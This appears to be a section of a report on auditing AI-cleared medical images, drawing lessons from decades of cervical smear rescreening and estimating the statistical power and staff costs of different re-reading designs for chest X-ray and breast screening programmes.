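All of this depends on someone knowing when something has changed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, with an alert whenever a scanner model appears for the first time. One algorithm had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description attached to the scans. The same kind of alert could automatically start a period of heavier re-reading.

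### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm from a chart with a limit of 4 is more likely to be false than true. If real doublings happen once every ten years, the hospital can expect one true alarm and more than two false ones in that time. The Royal College of Radiologists lists closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses to an alarm, while ATMON returns a site straight to full reading.

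After an audit alarm, a temporary return to full reading protects patients and also supplies the extra sample needed to check the alarm. The example hospital clears 5,000 X-rays a month. If radiologists read all of them before the reports go out, a new run of Wald's test would take about a month on average to show whether misses have doubled. The new test should leave out the misses that set off the alarm. Alarms select for unusually high counts, so including those misses would make a false alarm look real. In a large screening programme, where full reading is much more expensive, taking a larger sample first may be enough, unless the misses include a critical one or cluster on one scanner.

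Meanwhile, staff should check for causes other than the software: a change of auditors, a looser definition of a miss, or more disease among the patients. If the second test confirms the rise, the hospital also has to find patients who have already received a wrong normal report. The date when the chart last stood at zero is a rough estimate of when the problem began, so staff can start with later exams from the affected scanner or software version.

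The hospital also needs a rule for resuming clearance. Election audits offer a good model because they treat the announced result as unproven until the ballots support it. A hospital could likewise keep reading every exam until the data rule out a doubled miss rate. With the betting method, this takes an average of about 9,800 re-reads, or two months of full reading, if the software is back at baseline, and 3,000 if radiologists find no misses.

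## What happened when laboratories re-read negative cervical smears?

Laboratories have re-read negative cervical smears for decades, and their experience is a warning for imaging audits. In a large American trial, people rescreening negative smears overlooked about three-quarters of the abnormal ones they were given. When software chose which smears to rescreen, rescreening found several times as many misses. The software's successor cleared up to a quarter of smears without human reading, and the published checks found little disease among them.

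A cervical smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. A laboratory specialist called a cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. The abnormal grades, from least to most severe, are atypical cells of uncertain significance, low-grade lesions, high-grade lesions and cancer. A miss here is a smear reported as negative although it contains abnormal cells.

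### The American 10% rule

The US rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, implements the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which Congress passed in 1988. Under the text reproduced by OMB.report, a laboratory must review at least 10% of the cases that its staff interpret as negative. It must select these cases randomly from the total caseload and include patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. People often describe the rule as a 10% random rescreen, which leaves out the requirement to include these higher-risk patients. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must finish the review before the laboratory reports the result.

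The rule therefore combines a random sample with an enriched one, but does not fix the share of each. A laboratory that doesn't record each smear's chance of selection cannot calculate sampling weights, so it cannot estimate its miss rate from the share of misses among its rescreened smears. *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008) reports that the definition of "high risk" also varies widely between laboratories.

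In the system they describe, the laboratory's software marks every tenth negative case across the whole laboratory, so no one cytotechnologist can predict which cases will be chosen. The software then locks each marked case so that the first reader cannot change it. Supervisors can set a higher percentage for new staff or those in retraining, and they can use the errors they find for teaching.

Unpredictable selection may also make cytotechnologists more careful with every smear, since they cannot tell which ones a supervisor will check. This benefit is hard to measure and would not appear in a count of misses found.

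Rescreening directly finds few misses. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed a trial of 25,124 smears in which ordinary manual rescreening found 11 abnormal ones. The paper's percentages imply that the first readers had missed about 300, so the rescreen found around 4% of the misses. It lowered the laboratories' overall false negative rate by less than one percentage point.

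### Rescreeners overlooked most of the misses

A 10% sample would find few misses even with perfect readers, and these manual rescreeners overlooked 73% of the smears with atypical cells or worse. Their false negative rate was more than three times that of the first reading. A later paper, *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), rounds this to a rescreening sensitivity of 30% for atypical cells and 0% at higher grades.

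The 30% comes from finding only 11 of about 41 smears, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 42%. The 0% is even less certain, because few rescreened smears had higher-grade lesions. If there were five, for example, missing all of them would be consistent with a sensitivity of up to 45%.

It is not surprising that rescreeners did worse than first readers. The first reading removes the obvious abnormalities, and the abnormal smears it misses often contain only a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones. These smears are also rare, which makes readers less likely to report them.

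Weak rescreening makes a laboratory's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose 500 smears in a year are abnormal and first readers find 400, a sensitivity of 80%. If supervisors rescreened every negative smear with a sensitivity of 27%, they would find 27 of the 100 misses, and the laboratory would calculate its sensitivity as 400 out of 427, or 94%. If they rescreened only a tenth of the negative smears, found three misses and forgot to multiply by ten, the figure would be 99%. Most American laboratories that used rescreening reported sensitivities well above 95%, while the true figure estimated in large blinded studies was around 80%.

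### Why a quick look beforehand gives a better estimate

In rapid prescreening, the brief review comes before the full screening instead of after it. One cytotechnologist looks briefly at every smear and records whether it seems abnormal. A colleague then screens the smear fully without knowing the first opinion. If either of them thinks the smear is abnormal, a pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

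In the example above, suppose the quick look picks up 250 of the 500 abnormal smears, and full screening finds 200 of those 250. Full screening has then missed 50 out of 250, or 20%, which matches its true miss rate even though the quick look overlooked half of the abnormal smears. The calculation works because the quick reader sees the whole caseload, including abnormal smears that full screening will find. A rescreen of negatives excludes those smears, so it can't show how good the rescreener is.

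The method does assume that the two readers' errors are independent. If some smears are difficult for everyone, the calculated sensitivity is too high.

At McGill University's hospitals in Montreal, cytotechnologists prescreened 51,792 smears over 16 months, usually spending 45 to 90 seconds on each. Renshaw and colleagues calculated that full screening had a sensitivity of 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the second eight. Sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100% among individual cytotechnologists, although some had read only a few hundred smears.

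Indirect signals can track misses poorly, and they are most informative when performance is already bad. In the same data, cytotechnologists who reported more abnormal smears in the first period also had higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation fell to 0.28 in the second period, and was close to zero in a subset chosen to have an overall sensitivity of 95%. Part of that decline was inevitable, because removing the weaker readers leaves less variation to explain. The samples were also small, with never more than 15 readers. But the pattern fits the arithmetic for breast screening, where doubling the misses hardly changes the cancer detection rate.

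An imaging department can apply the logic of prescreening by having radiologists read a random sample of all exams without seeing the AI's output. The share of their confirmed findings that come from exams the AI would have cleared is an estimate of how often it misses disease. A mixed worklist allows a version that takes less work if two radiologists already read each exam that the AI sends on. The cancers one reader finds can then be used to test the other, much like seeded cases. But these cancers are probably easier to see than the ones the AI misses, so the test would overstate how well the auditor detects the AI's misses.

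### Choosing smears by score

The FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC System in September 1995, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The machine scanned smears that people had already called negative and scored each for its likelihood of being abnormal. The laboratory then rescreened roughly the top-scoring 10%. This was an enriched audit like those hospitals could now run on AI-cleared exams, except that the score came from a separate machine rather than the reader being audited.

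Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested the system at six centres on 14,914 smears, nearly all of them negative on first reading. Cytotechnologists rescreened every smear so the team could compare the number of misses in the top-scoring 10% with the number in a random 10%. The top-scoring group contained three to five times as many. It held 35% of all misses and 52% of those with low-grade lesions or worse.

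These results are more useful for finding misses than for measuring how often they occur. If the top 10% holds 35% of the misses, the formula for stratified samples implies that a laboratory could estimate its miss rate with only about 9% fewer rescreens than a uniform sample would need. If it holds 52%, the laboratory would need 22% fewer. The trial identified misses by human rescreening, so the percentages leave out any miss that the second reader also overlooked.

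In a companion study at five sites, Patten and colleagues ran AutoPap on smears that people had already found to be abnormal:

| Diagnosis | Archived smears | Share in the top-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical glandular cells | 243 | 34% |
| Low-grade lesion | 412 | 57% |
| High-grade lesion | 385 | 82% |
| Cancer | 139 | 78% |

The machine performed well on the most dangerous lesions overall, but about 31 of the 139 cancers fell outside the top 10% of scores. So did two-thirds of the atypical glandular cells, which come from a different tissue than most cervical abnormalities. An audit guided only by this score would have given a laboratory little warning that its staff were missing glandular disease.

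AutoPap also seemed to help in routine use. Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, compared six months in which a laboratory used AutoPap and high-risk status to choose smears for rescreening with the previous year, when it rescreened high-risk smears and a random 10%. Rescreening found 353 abnormal smears, including 13 with high-grade lesions. The detection rate for misses rose 2.3-fold for atypical cells and 5.6-fold for high-grade lesions. But the laboratory rescreened 7,965 of its 31,240 negative smears, or about 25%, so some of the increase may reflect more rescreening.

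The trial that Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur analysed suggests that enrichment also helps rescreeners recognise the abnormal smears they see. They overlooked 34% of the abnormal smears among those that AutoPap selected, compared with 73% under ordinary selection. They found 80 abnormal smears instead of 11, both because AutoPap had given them more abnormal smears to review and because they missed a smaller share. Perhaps they searched harder because abnormal smears were less rare, or because they knew a machine had found something suspicious. Either effect would help an enriched imaging audit, but would complicate comparisons between bands, because auditors might be more sensitive in the bands with more misses.

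AutoPap's rival PAPNET, which displayed suspicious-looking cells for a person to review, did not do as well. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) describes a test on 5,478 smears at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, where PAPNET found only a few more abnormal smears than manual rescreening, at a relatively high cost.

### Smears that nobody read

NeoPath next wanted AutoPap to read smears first. An FDA advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for more prospective studies (The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*). The Gray Sheet later reported that the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, after the company submitted new data. The FDA approved this use in May 1998. The supporting trial covered more than 25,000 smears from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

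The AutoPap Primary Screening System could label up to 25% of smears as needing no further review. Under the approval statement reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the system had to select at least 15% of all successfully processed smears for a second manual review, and laboratories were not to use it on smears they considered high risk. The FDA extended approval to a type of liquid-based slide in 2001, and the system later became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler (*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*).

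The second reviews were for smears that a person had already read once. The 10% rule did not clearly cover the smears the machine had cleared either, because its text applies to cases "interpreted by individuals" as negative, and no individual had interpreted these. Laboratories could choose to re-read some of them, but the American rules do not seem to have required an audit for the machine's misses.

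The closest precedent for auditing AI-cleared exams is a study by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised in *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). Staff rapidly reviewed 24,503 smears that AutoPap had cleared. They called 98.6% negative and found 31 with changes suspicious enough to matter, or 1.3 per 1,000. After follow-up, the team estimated that 99.99% of the cleared smears were truly negative, which implies two or three cases of disease among them. However, only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear did so, and a rapid review can miss disease. Even if the estimate is correct, two or three cases are far too few to show whether the miss rate has doubled.

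MAVARIC was a British randomised trial that compared manual reading with machine-assisted reading. FocalPoint cleared 4,569 of 20,882 smears, or 22%, and people read them all anyway. Biopsies confirmed precancer serious enough to need treatment, or worse, in ten of the women whose smears it had cleared. That is 2.2 per 1,000 cleared smears and 3.1% of all such disease found in the comparison. The trial had added some samples from clinics for women with suspected abnormalities. With routine screening samples alone, the share missed would have been below 1%. Like PRAIM's count, these figures are lower bounds.

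The machine was more successful at clearing smears than at helping people read them. Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading in relative terms. According to Kitchener and colleagues, in most of the missed cases the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells, but the reader had not recognised them. The team judged the machine reliable at clearing smears and thought this could save staff time even if laboratories kept some rapid manual review as a check.

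The practice did not become universal. A rival product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, requires a cytotechnologist to look at selected parts of every slide (Hologic, 2021). According to the FDA, the same company's newer Genius system uses AI to assist people who review digital images of slides.

### A minute for every negative smear

British laboratories gave every negative smear a second look lasting about a minute, instead of rescreening a tenth of them at normal speed. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England did this by 1999. Experts had recommended the quick second look over the 10% rescreen because it appeared to prevent at least as many false negatives. At least two Welsh laboratories added known positive slides to see whether staff would notice them.

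A rapid rescreen of every negative smear does not need to be very sensitive to do better than a full rescreen of 10%. Per 100 negative smears, a full rescreen of ten takes about 48 minutes at the fastest pace that American rules allow, and at 27% sensitivity it finds about 2.7% of the misses. A one-minute look at all 100 takes about twice as long, so it finds more misses per hour if it catches more than about 6% of them. Pantanowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which rapid rescreening of every negative smear did better than rescreening either a random 10% or smears selected by clinical risk, though they doubt that a large or short-staffed laboratory could manage it. Okonda, Wright and Michelow (2009) report in *The status of cervical cytology in Swaziland, Southern Africa* that staff shortages in the country's only cytology laboratory meant that neither method was always possible.

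For measuring a miss rate, looking at everything removes the uncertainty due to sampling but not the error due to weak reading.

Wales combined the two approaches when it introduced FocalPoint in October 2012. Staff had to check about 20% of the smears that the machine classified as negative before the laboratory could issue a report. This is the clearest example here of a programme requiring people to re-read machine-cleared cases, but Castanon does not report how many misses the checks found. In 2018 Wales began screening first for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, so the number of smears fell sharply.

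### What the Polish auditors saw in normal smears

Laboratories can also start from a diagnosis and re-read the patient's earlier negative smears. American laboratories must do this for smears from the previous five years whenever they diagnose a high-grade lesion or cancer. Hindsight can bias this review, because a reviewer who knows that cancer followed may see signs of it in a smear that most colleagues would have called negative.

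Polish researchers guarded against this by mixing the smears with others chosen at random. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, identified 613 negative smears from women who developed invasive cervical cancer within 42 months. Laboratories could not or would not supply 182 of them. After further exclusions, three pathologists, each with more than 30 years of experience, independently reviewed 374 of the smears together with 866 random ones. They knew the purpose of the audit but not how many smears of each kind it contained. At least two of the three had to agree on a verdict.

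| Verdict | Negative smears before cancer (374) | Random smears reported normal (830) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory for evaluation | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No agreement | 8.6% | 6.4% |

The pathologists called more than half of the pre-cancer smears abnormal, but they also called almost a quarter of the random normal smears abnormal. Most of their abnormal verdicts on the random smears were probably false alarms, because the programme had originally reported only 2.6% of all smears as abnormal. If the pathologists were equally prone to false alarms in both groups, about 40% of the pre-cancer smears would have had a real visible abnormality. Without the random smears, the audit would have suggested that the original readers overlooked visible abnormalities in more than half of the pre-cancer cases.

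Macios and colleagues conclude that misinterpretation was the main reason for the false negatives. This may be right, but the random smears make it less certain than it would seem from the 54.6% alone. The pathologists also agreed with one another on the random smears only slightly more often than by chance. Experience did not make them a reliable standard, and an imaging audit that used a panel of senior radiologists would need the same kind of control.

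Re-reading cannot find some misses, because the person who took the smear did not collect the abnormal cells. Estimates of how often this happens differ greatly. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites one study that attributed 81% of the negative smears that preceded cancer to sampling errors. The equivalent in breast screening is an interval cancer that was invisible on the earlier mammogram.

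### Regrading in diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye, uses similar checks. In England, a second grader has routinely looked at a sample, typically 10%, of the photographs that a first grader called normal. In the early 2010s, Scotland introduced software that separates photographs without disease from those a person needs to grade. Mild retinopathy is common among people with diabetes, so a 10% sample of eye photographs called normal should contain far more misses than the same percentage of mammograms, though many would matter little.

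### What carries over to imaging AI

The poor sensitivity of rescreening is the most important lesson for imaging, but the 27% figure may not apply directly. A rescreener can miss a few abnormal cells by never looking at them, whereas a radiologist can see a whole chest X-ray at once. On the other hand, misses are rarer in imaging. McGill's figures imply about 5 misses per 1,000 negative smears, five times the chest baseline and about 30 times the breast baseline. A hospital that has not measured its auditors' sensitivity should at least consider how its plan would fare if that sensitivity were below the assumed 70%. At 27%, the chest audit would need about 33,600 re-reads instead of 12,900.

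The argument that rescreening deters careless work does not apply to software, which performs the same whether or not someone might check its results. The argument that rescreening teaches applies only in part. A supervisor can show a cytotechnologist an error the same day, but a hospital usually has to send a missed case to the manufacturer and wait for an update. A miss by software can be more informative than a miss by a person, because the same version of an algorithm will probably repeat its mistake on similar images, while a tired cytotechnologist may never repeat a particular mistake. One confirmed miss by software therefore justifies a search for similar exams among those already cleared.

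The five-year look-back would suit AI-cleared exams well. Whenever a patient is diagnosed with cancer, staff could retrieve any exam that the AI had cleared in the preceding years and have radiologists review it, mixed in with randomly chosen cleared exams. This takes far fewer readings than a random audit and can reveal misses at any AI score, including exams the AI rated as clearly normal. It is slow, because a miss can be found only after the cancer is diagnosed, and it needs a link to a cancer registry to catch patients diagnosed elsewhere. Digital images are easier to retrieve than glass slides, if the hospital keeps them along with the AI score and software version.

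## What does each design cost?

Reading the images accounts for less of a breast audit's cost than the discussions and recalls that follow. One radiologist needs about 577 hours to re-read 53,300 cleared mammograms, and the follow-up takes about twice as long. The chest audit needs only 20 to 35 hours of reading under most designs, so choosing among those designs has little effect on cost. Whether a site can afford an audit depends mainly on how many exams it clears.

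### The bill for a breast audit

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. At 39 seconds each, reading 53,300 exams takes about 577 hours (53,300 × 39 ÷ 3,600).

We can estimate the rest of the audit's workload by scaling down the counts that Eisemann and colleagues give for the 262,055 tagged exams. Those exams led to 13,486 consensus conferences, so 53,300 re-reads would lead to 53,300 × 13,486 ÷ 262,055, or about 2,740. The same calculation gives 624 recalls, 34 biopsies and 9 cancers.

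For Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) allows five minutes for a consensus discussion, with an average of 2.5 radiologists present, and an hour of one radiologist's time for a recall. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a reading at €2.70, a conference at €5.40 and a recall at €371.

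| | Number | Radiologist time for each | Hours | Cost at Swedish prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reads | 53,300 | 39 seconds | 577 | €144,000 |
| Consensus discussions | 2,740 | 12.5 minutes | 571 | €15,000 |
| Recalls | 624 | 1 hour | 624 | €231,000 |
| Total | | | 1,772 | €390,000 |

That is 1.4 years of a radiologist's work, using the Norwegian figure of 180 seven-hour working days a year. The discussion time is deliberately high. The measured average in Norway was 2 minutes 12 seconds, which would cut the 571 hours to about 250. The reading time is probably too low, because the radiologists in PRAIM could see the "normal" tag. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that chest X-rays AI had classified as normal took 10.8 seconds to read when radiologists could see its result and 13.1 seconds when they could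 not. If hiding the tag increased mammogram reading time by the same 21%, the re-reads would take about 700 hours.

PRAIM's rates also come from double reading, but an audit might use only one reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 screening exams, the first reader alone recalled 23.4 healthy women per 1,000, compared with 28.7 for both readers. A single auditor would therefore recall about 18% fewer healthy women. But the first reader also found 12% fewer cancers, so the sample would have to be about 13% larger to find as many, which would cancel more than half of that reduction in recalls.

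About 615 of the 624 recalled women would be healthy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, counts false positives as a harm because they cause medical costs and discomfort and may make women less likely to attend later rounds. Radiologists in the old programme, who read every exam, would have recalled many of the same women, so the audit reverses a small part of the reduction in recalls that clearing brought.

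### Published costs of double reading and monitoring

Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, compared the costs of the two methods for 28,636 mammograms in Barcelona. Reading staff cost €255,363 with double reading and €123,052 with single reading, a difference of €4.62 per mammogram. Including further tests, double reading cost €16,684 for each extra cancer found, and Posso and colleagues concluded that it did not appear cost-effective. At Swedish prices, the breast audit would cost about €43,000 per cancer found at baseline. Although the prices are from different years, the audit is clearly an expensive way to find cancers, so a hospital has to justify it by the faults it could reveal.

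The price of a reading varies widely. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, use £25.11 for the UK, roughly ten times the Swedish figure. They weighted this price for staff mix, workload and arbitration. At the average salary they quote, it would pay for about 17 minutes of a radiologist's time if British radiologists worked the same number of hours a year as Norwegian ones, so it must cover much more than looking at the images.

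No published economic study seems to estimate the cost of re-reading AI-cleared exams. Economic evidence on imaging AI in general is thin. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* cites a systematic review that found only ten cost-effectiveness studies in radiology, all based on modelling. The closest figure to a monitoring cost is Hill and Roadevin's £3.89 per screen, which covers IT, governance and staff time for implementation and oversight. This is nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee.

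Even at £25.11 a reading, 53,300 re-reads would cost £1.34 million, or 69p for each of the UK programme's 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24. When Hill and Roadevin doubled the cost of the AI, adding £5.91 per screen, reading by AI alone was still the best value of their four strategies. A national audit would therefore hardly change their result, though the follow-up would add to the 69p.

Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, offer a costing method that a hospital could adapt. They multiply the time each activity takes by the cost of the staff and equipment involved, and include the recurring costs of running the AI. In their example, software that finds blocked arteries in stroke patients breaks even at about 3,992 patients a year. This threshold depends partly on how long staff spend verifying the software's output.

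Peer review gives some idea of the practical burden. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate for RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's review programme, that re-reading 5% of just five types of exam would take a radiologist more than 60 hours a year. In *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants*, a radiologist's check of a research scan cost about $23, and 70% of that was for the radiologist's labour.

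Auditors may also not finish their assigned reviews. In the pilot study *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists completed 76% of 2,241 assigned reviews, and one completed 26%. At a 76% completion rate, a hospital would have to assign about 11,900 chest X-rays to get 9,060 re-reads. If auditors tended to skip difficult exams, the sample would no longer be random, so protected time for auditing is worth paying for.

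### Four designs for the chest example

The next table uses the three score bands from the earlier chest example and the 13.1-second reading time that Shin and colleagues measured with the AI's result hidden. If misses double in every band, each design has an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

| Design | Re-reads | Reading hours | Misses found per 1,000 re-reads | Re-reads in the lowest band | Unbiased miss rate? | Can it see confident misses? |
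|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9,060 | 33 | 1.0 | 5,440 | Yes | Yes |
| Stratified by score (Neyman) | 5,650 | 21 | 2.3 | 1,750 | Yes | Yes, but less precisely |
| Top band only | 1,510 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0 | No | No |
| Half uniform, half Neyman | 6,250 | 23 | 1.6 | 2,840 | Yes | Yes |

The simpler normal approximation gives about 8,000, 5,000, 1,300 and 5,500 re-reads. The stratified figures are the uniform sample size multiplied by each design's variance ratio. Top-band sampling appears to need so few re-reads only because the table assumes that misses double in that band too.

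These hour estimates are probably too low, because Shin and colleagues left out the 12% of X-rays that took longer than 51 seconds to read. If each re-read took a full minute, the uniform audit would need 151 hours.

If auditors wrongly flag 3% of normal X-rays, the uniform design produces about 270 false positives and the stratified design about 170. Allowing five minutes to check each against earlier images brings the total work to about 56 hours for the uniform design and 35 for the stratified one. At the Swedish rate of €79 an hour, the stratified design saves about €1,700. The staff time needed to set up the bands, extract the scores and check the weights could easily cost that much, so a hospital planning a single chest audit may do better with a uniform sample.

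Enrichment saves more time in breast screening, where cutting the sample from 53,300 exams to between 39,000 and 48,000 would save roughly 180 to 480 hours, including follow-up. The true saving may be smaller, because higher-scoring exams probably lead to more discussions and recalls. Keeping half of the sample random adds little work in either setting. In the chest example, it adds about two hours of reading to the stratified design.

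Neither chest figure is large compared with the price of the software. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts a licence for one application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, before deployment costs. The reading time for the uniform audit would cost about €2,600.

### How much of the saved time does an audit use?

A chest X-ray normally has one reader, so the share of saved reading time that an audit uses is simply the share of cleared exams that radiologists re-read:

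| Chest X-rays cleared a year | Uniform | Stratified | Top band only | Half uniform, half Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 45% | 28% | 8% | 31% |
| 60,000 | 15% | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 (national) | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The middle row is the hospital from the monthly monitoring example, which clears 5,000 X-rays a month. Re-reading 1,000 of them for its chart would use 20%. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* assumes that AI could take over 40% of the time radiologists spend on radiographs. A uniform audit at this hospital would reduce that share to 34%.

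The total saving is modest to begin with. At 13.1 seconds each, 60,000 X-rays take about 218 hours to read, worth some €17,000, which may not cover the AI licence. Lyth and colleagues found a similar balance in breast screening. Using AI to replace one of two readers for low-scoring exams saved €20,703 in reading costs per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, but the licences cost €20,840. They argue for the AI on the grounds that it finds cancers earlier.

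Radiologists' time matters as well as money, because radiologists are scarce. Nash and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall in the UK and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* quotes a researcher who expects savings mainly where AI replaces scarce staff. The researcher's group also recommends monitoring performance over time.

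In breast screening, each exam that AI clears saves two readings, which together take 78 seconds. It also avoids the occasional discussion and recall, which average another 81 seconds per exam at PRAIM's rates and the Norwegian times. A re-read by one auditor takes 39 seconds, plus the same average of 81 seconds for discussion and recall.

| Programme | Cleared exams | Re-reads | Share of saved reading time | Share with follow-up included |
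|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median PRAIM unit, 20 months | 23,000 | 23,000 | 50% | 75% |
| Programme the size of Norway's, one year | 140,000 | 53,300 | 19% | 29% |
| UK programme, one year | 1.1 million | 53,300 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The single unit gives up three-quarters of the work it saves and has only about an even chance of detecting a doubling. If its programme normally used one reader, it would save nothing. Across the UK, clearing exams with AI would free about 39 years of radiologists' work annually, and the audit would use 1.4 of them. The Royal College of Radiologists wants monitoring to be proportionate, so that it does not cancel out the productivity gained. For breast screening, only a shared audit meets that condition. A sequential test would reduce the average amount of audit work by a further 40% to 50%.

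### Weighing the audit against a late alarm

The samples so far rest on conventional choices of 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. A programme can instead choose the number of re-reads that makes the cost of auditing plus the expected harm from late alarms as small as possible. For an audit that runs all year, the annual total is

cost = c × r + f × (K / r) × M × H

Here r is the number of re-reads a year and c the net cost of each. The number of faults expected per year is f, and K is the number of re-reads the chart needs to detect one, so K / r is the delay in years. M is the number of extra misses a year while the fault lasts, and H is the harm from each. More re-reads raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

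r = √(f × K × M × H / c)

The harm is the hardest part to quantify. Health economists measure it in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. In the Swedish model, AI moved about 17 cancers per 1,000 women from diagnosis between screens to diagnosis at screening, and the women gained 10.8 QALYs, about 0.6 per cancer. In the British model, replacing one reader with AI increased the cancers found at screening by 219 per 100,000 women and gained 19 QALYs, about 0.09 per cancer. The Swedish figure is probably too high for this purpose, because cancers that appear between screens tend to be more aggressive whether or not a radiologist could have found them earlier.

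Take a programme the size of Norway's, and suppose that a missed cancer costs a quarter of a QALY. Lyth and colleagues value a QALY at €50,000, which makes H €12,500. At Swedish prices a re-read costs €7.30 with follow-up, but it also has a 1.7 in 10,000 chance of finding a cancer, worth €2.10 on average, so c is €5.20. A doubling adds 24 misses a year, the chart needs about 31,000 re-reads to detect it, and the programme expects one such fault in ten years. The formula gives about 13,400 re-reads a year:

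| Re-reads a year | Average delay | Extra misses before the alarm | Audit cost a year | Expected harm a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.2 years | 149 | €26,000 | €186,000 | €212,000 |
| 13,400 | 2.3 years | 56 | €70,000 | €69,000 | €139,000 |
| 30,000 | 1.0 year | 25 | €156,000 | €31,000 | €187,000 |
| 53,300 | 7 months | 14 | €277,000 | €17,000 | €295,000 |

A doubling of the miss rate does limited harm in a programme of this size, even if it goes undetected for more than two years. A tenfold rise would add misses nine times as fast as a doubling, but the chart would detect it in under three months, after about 47 extra misses. The harm before an alarm is therefore similar for small and large faults, so the answer depends less on the fault size assumed.

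The best number is more sensitive to the other guesses, although the square root reduces their effect. It falls to about 7,200 with the British estimate of harm and rises to about 32,000 with the Swedish one. If a reading cost ten times as much, it would be about 5,600. Four times as many faults would double it. The calculation leaves out the anxiety of healthy women who are recalled and the loss of public trust if a fault went unnoticed for years. A programme might reasonably set a maximum delay, such as one year, and pay the extra €48,000 a year that the third row implies.

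Expensive checking also slowed recovery in a simulated system. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested software that decides when to buy expert labels for images of tissue samples. When the price of a label rose tenfold, the time to detect a shift barely changed, from 20 to 21 on the study's scale, but recovery time rose from 58 to 70. The software relied more on cautious fallback modes while it waited, similar to how a screening programme could return to full reading.

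The best number of re-reads grows with the square root of the number of exams cleared. The UK programme clears about eight times as many exams as a programme the size of Norway's, but under the same assumptions its best number is about 37,000 re-reads a year, just under three times as many. That is 3.4% of its cleared exams, compared with almost 10% in the smaller programme. The UK programme would also detect a doubling in ten months, instead of more than two years.
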